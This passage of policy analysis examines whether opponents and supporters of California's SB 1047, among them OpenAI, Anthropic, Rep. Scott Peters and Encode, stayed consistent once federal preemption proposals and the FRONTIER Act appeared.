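In 2024, an opponent of SB 1047 could call frontier safety a federal matter without explaining what federal law should require. Later proposals to displace state law made that harder. An opponent who wanted fewer rules could accept a moratorium, but one who only wanted the rules to be federal would want a federal duty to replace each state duty that Congress removed.

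OpenAI moved toward fewer binding rules. According to CSIS, the company openly advocated licensing for powerful frontier models in 2023. In its 2024 letter on SB 1047, it asked for federal policy instead of state law. Then in March 2025 it proposed to the White House science office that companies working voluntarily with the federal government get relief from state rules on frontier models. A company could then have avoided a state audit by joining a partnership it was free to leave. The proposal shows that OpenAI was willing to give up state rules without binding federal ones. Its 2024 argument may still have been sincere, since a company can believe that Washington is the right regulator and also prefer light regulation.

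Scott Peters, a California Democrat, was one of the eight House members who asked Newsom to veto SB 1047. In 2026 he sponsored both the Great American draft and the FRONTIER Act. In Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), he called for uniform safety standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork". Opposing a state law and then supporting a federal one with audits and daily fines is consistent with the argument for federal control.

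The record is less clear for Lofgren and Pelosi. Both voted against the budget bill that contained the moratorium, but so did every other House Democrat, and Democrats had many reasons to oppose the bill that were unrelated to AI.

The proposal to split federal and state authority at model development also dates from the dispute over SB 1047. In June 2024 Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein argued in Lawfare that Congress should preempt state laws on developing models, because one state's rules would affect development nationwide. The Great American draft divided authority in nearly the same place but also required federal audits.

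Federal proposals also tested supporters of SB 1047, many of whom had said they would prefer a good federal law. Anthropic, which had cautiously favored the amended bill, opposed the 2025 moratorium and asked for a national transparency standard. By October 2026 it was circulating a bill that would override some state laws. Encode, one of SB 1047's sponsors, had challenged House Democrats in 2024 to write a federal law. When Trahan and Obernolte wrote the FRONTIER Act, Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, called it "very much a step in the right direction", despite its ceiling on state audits.
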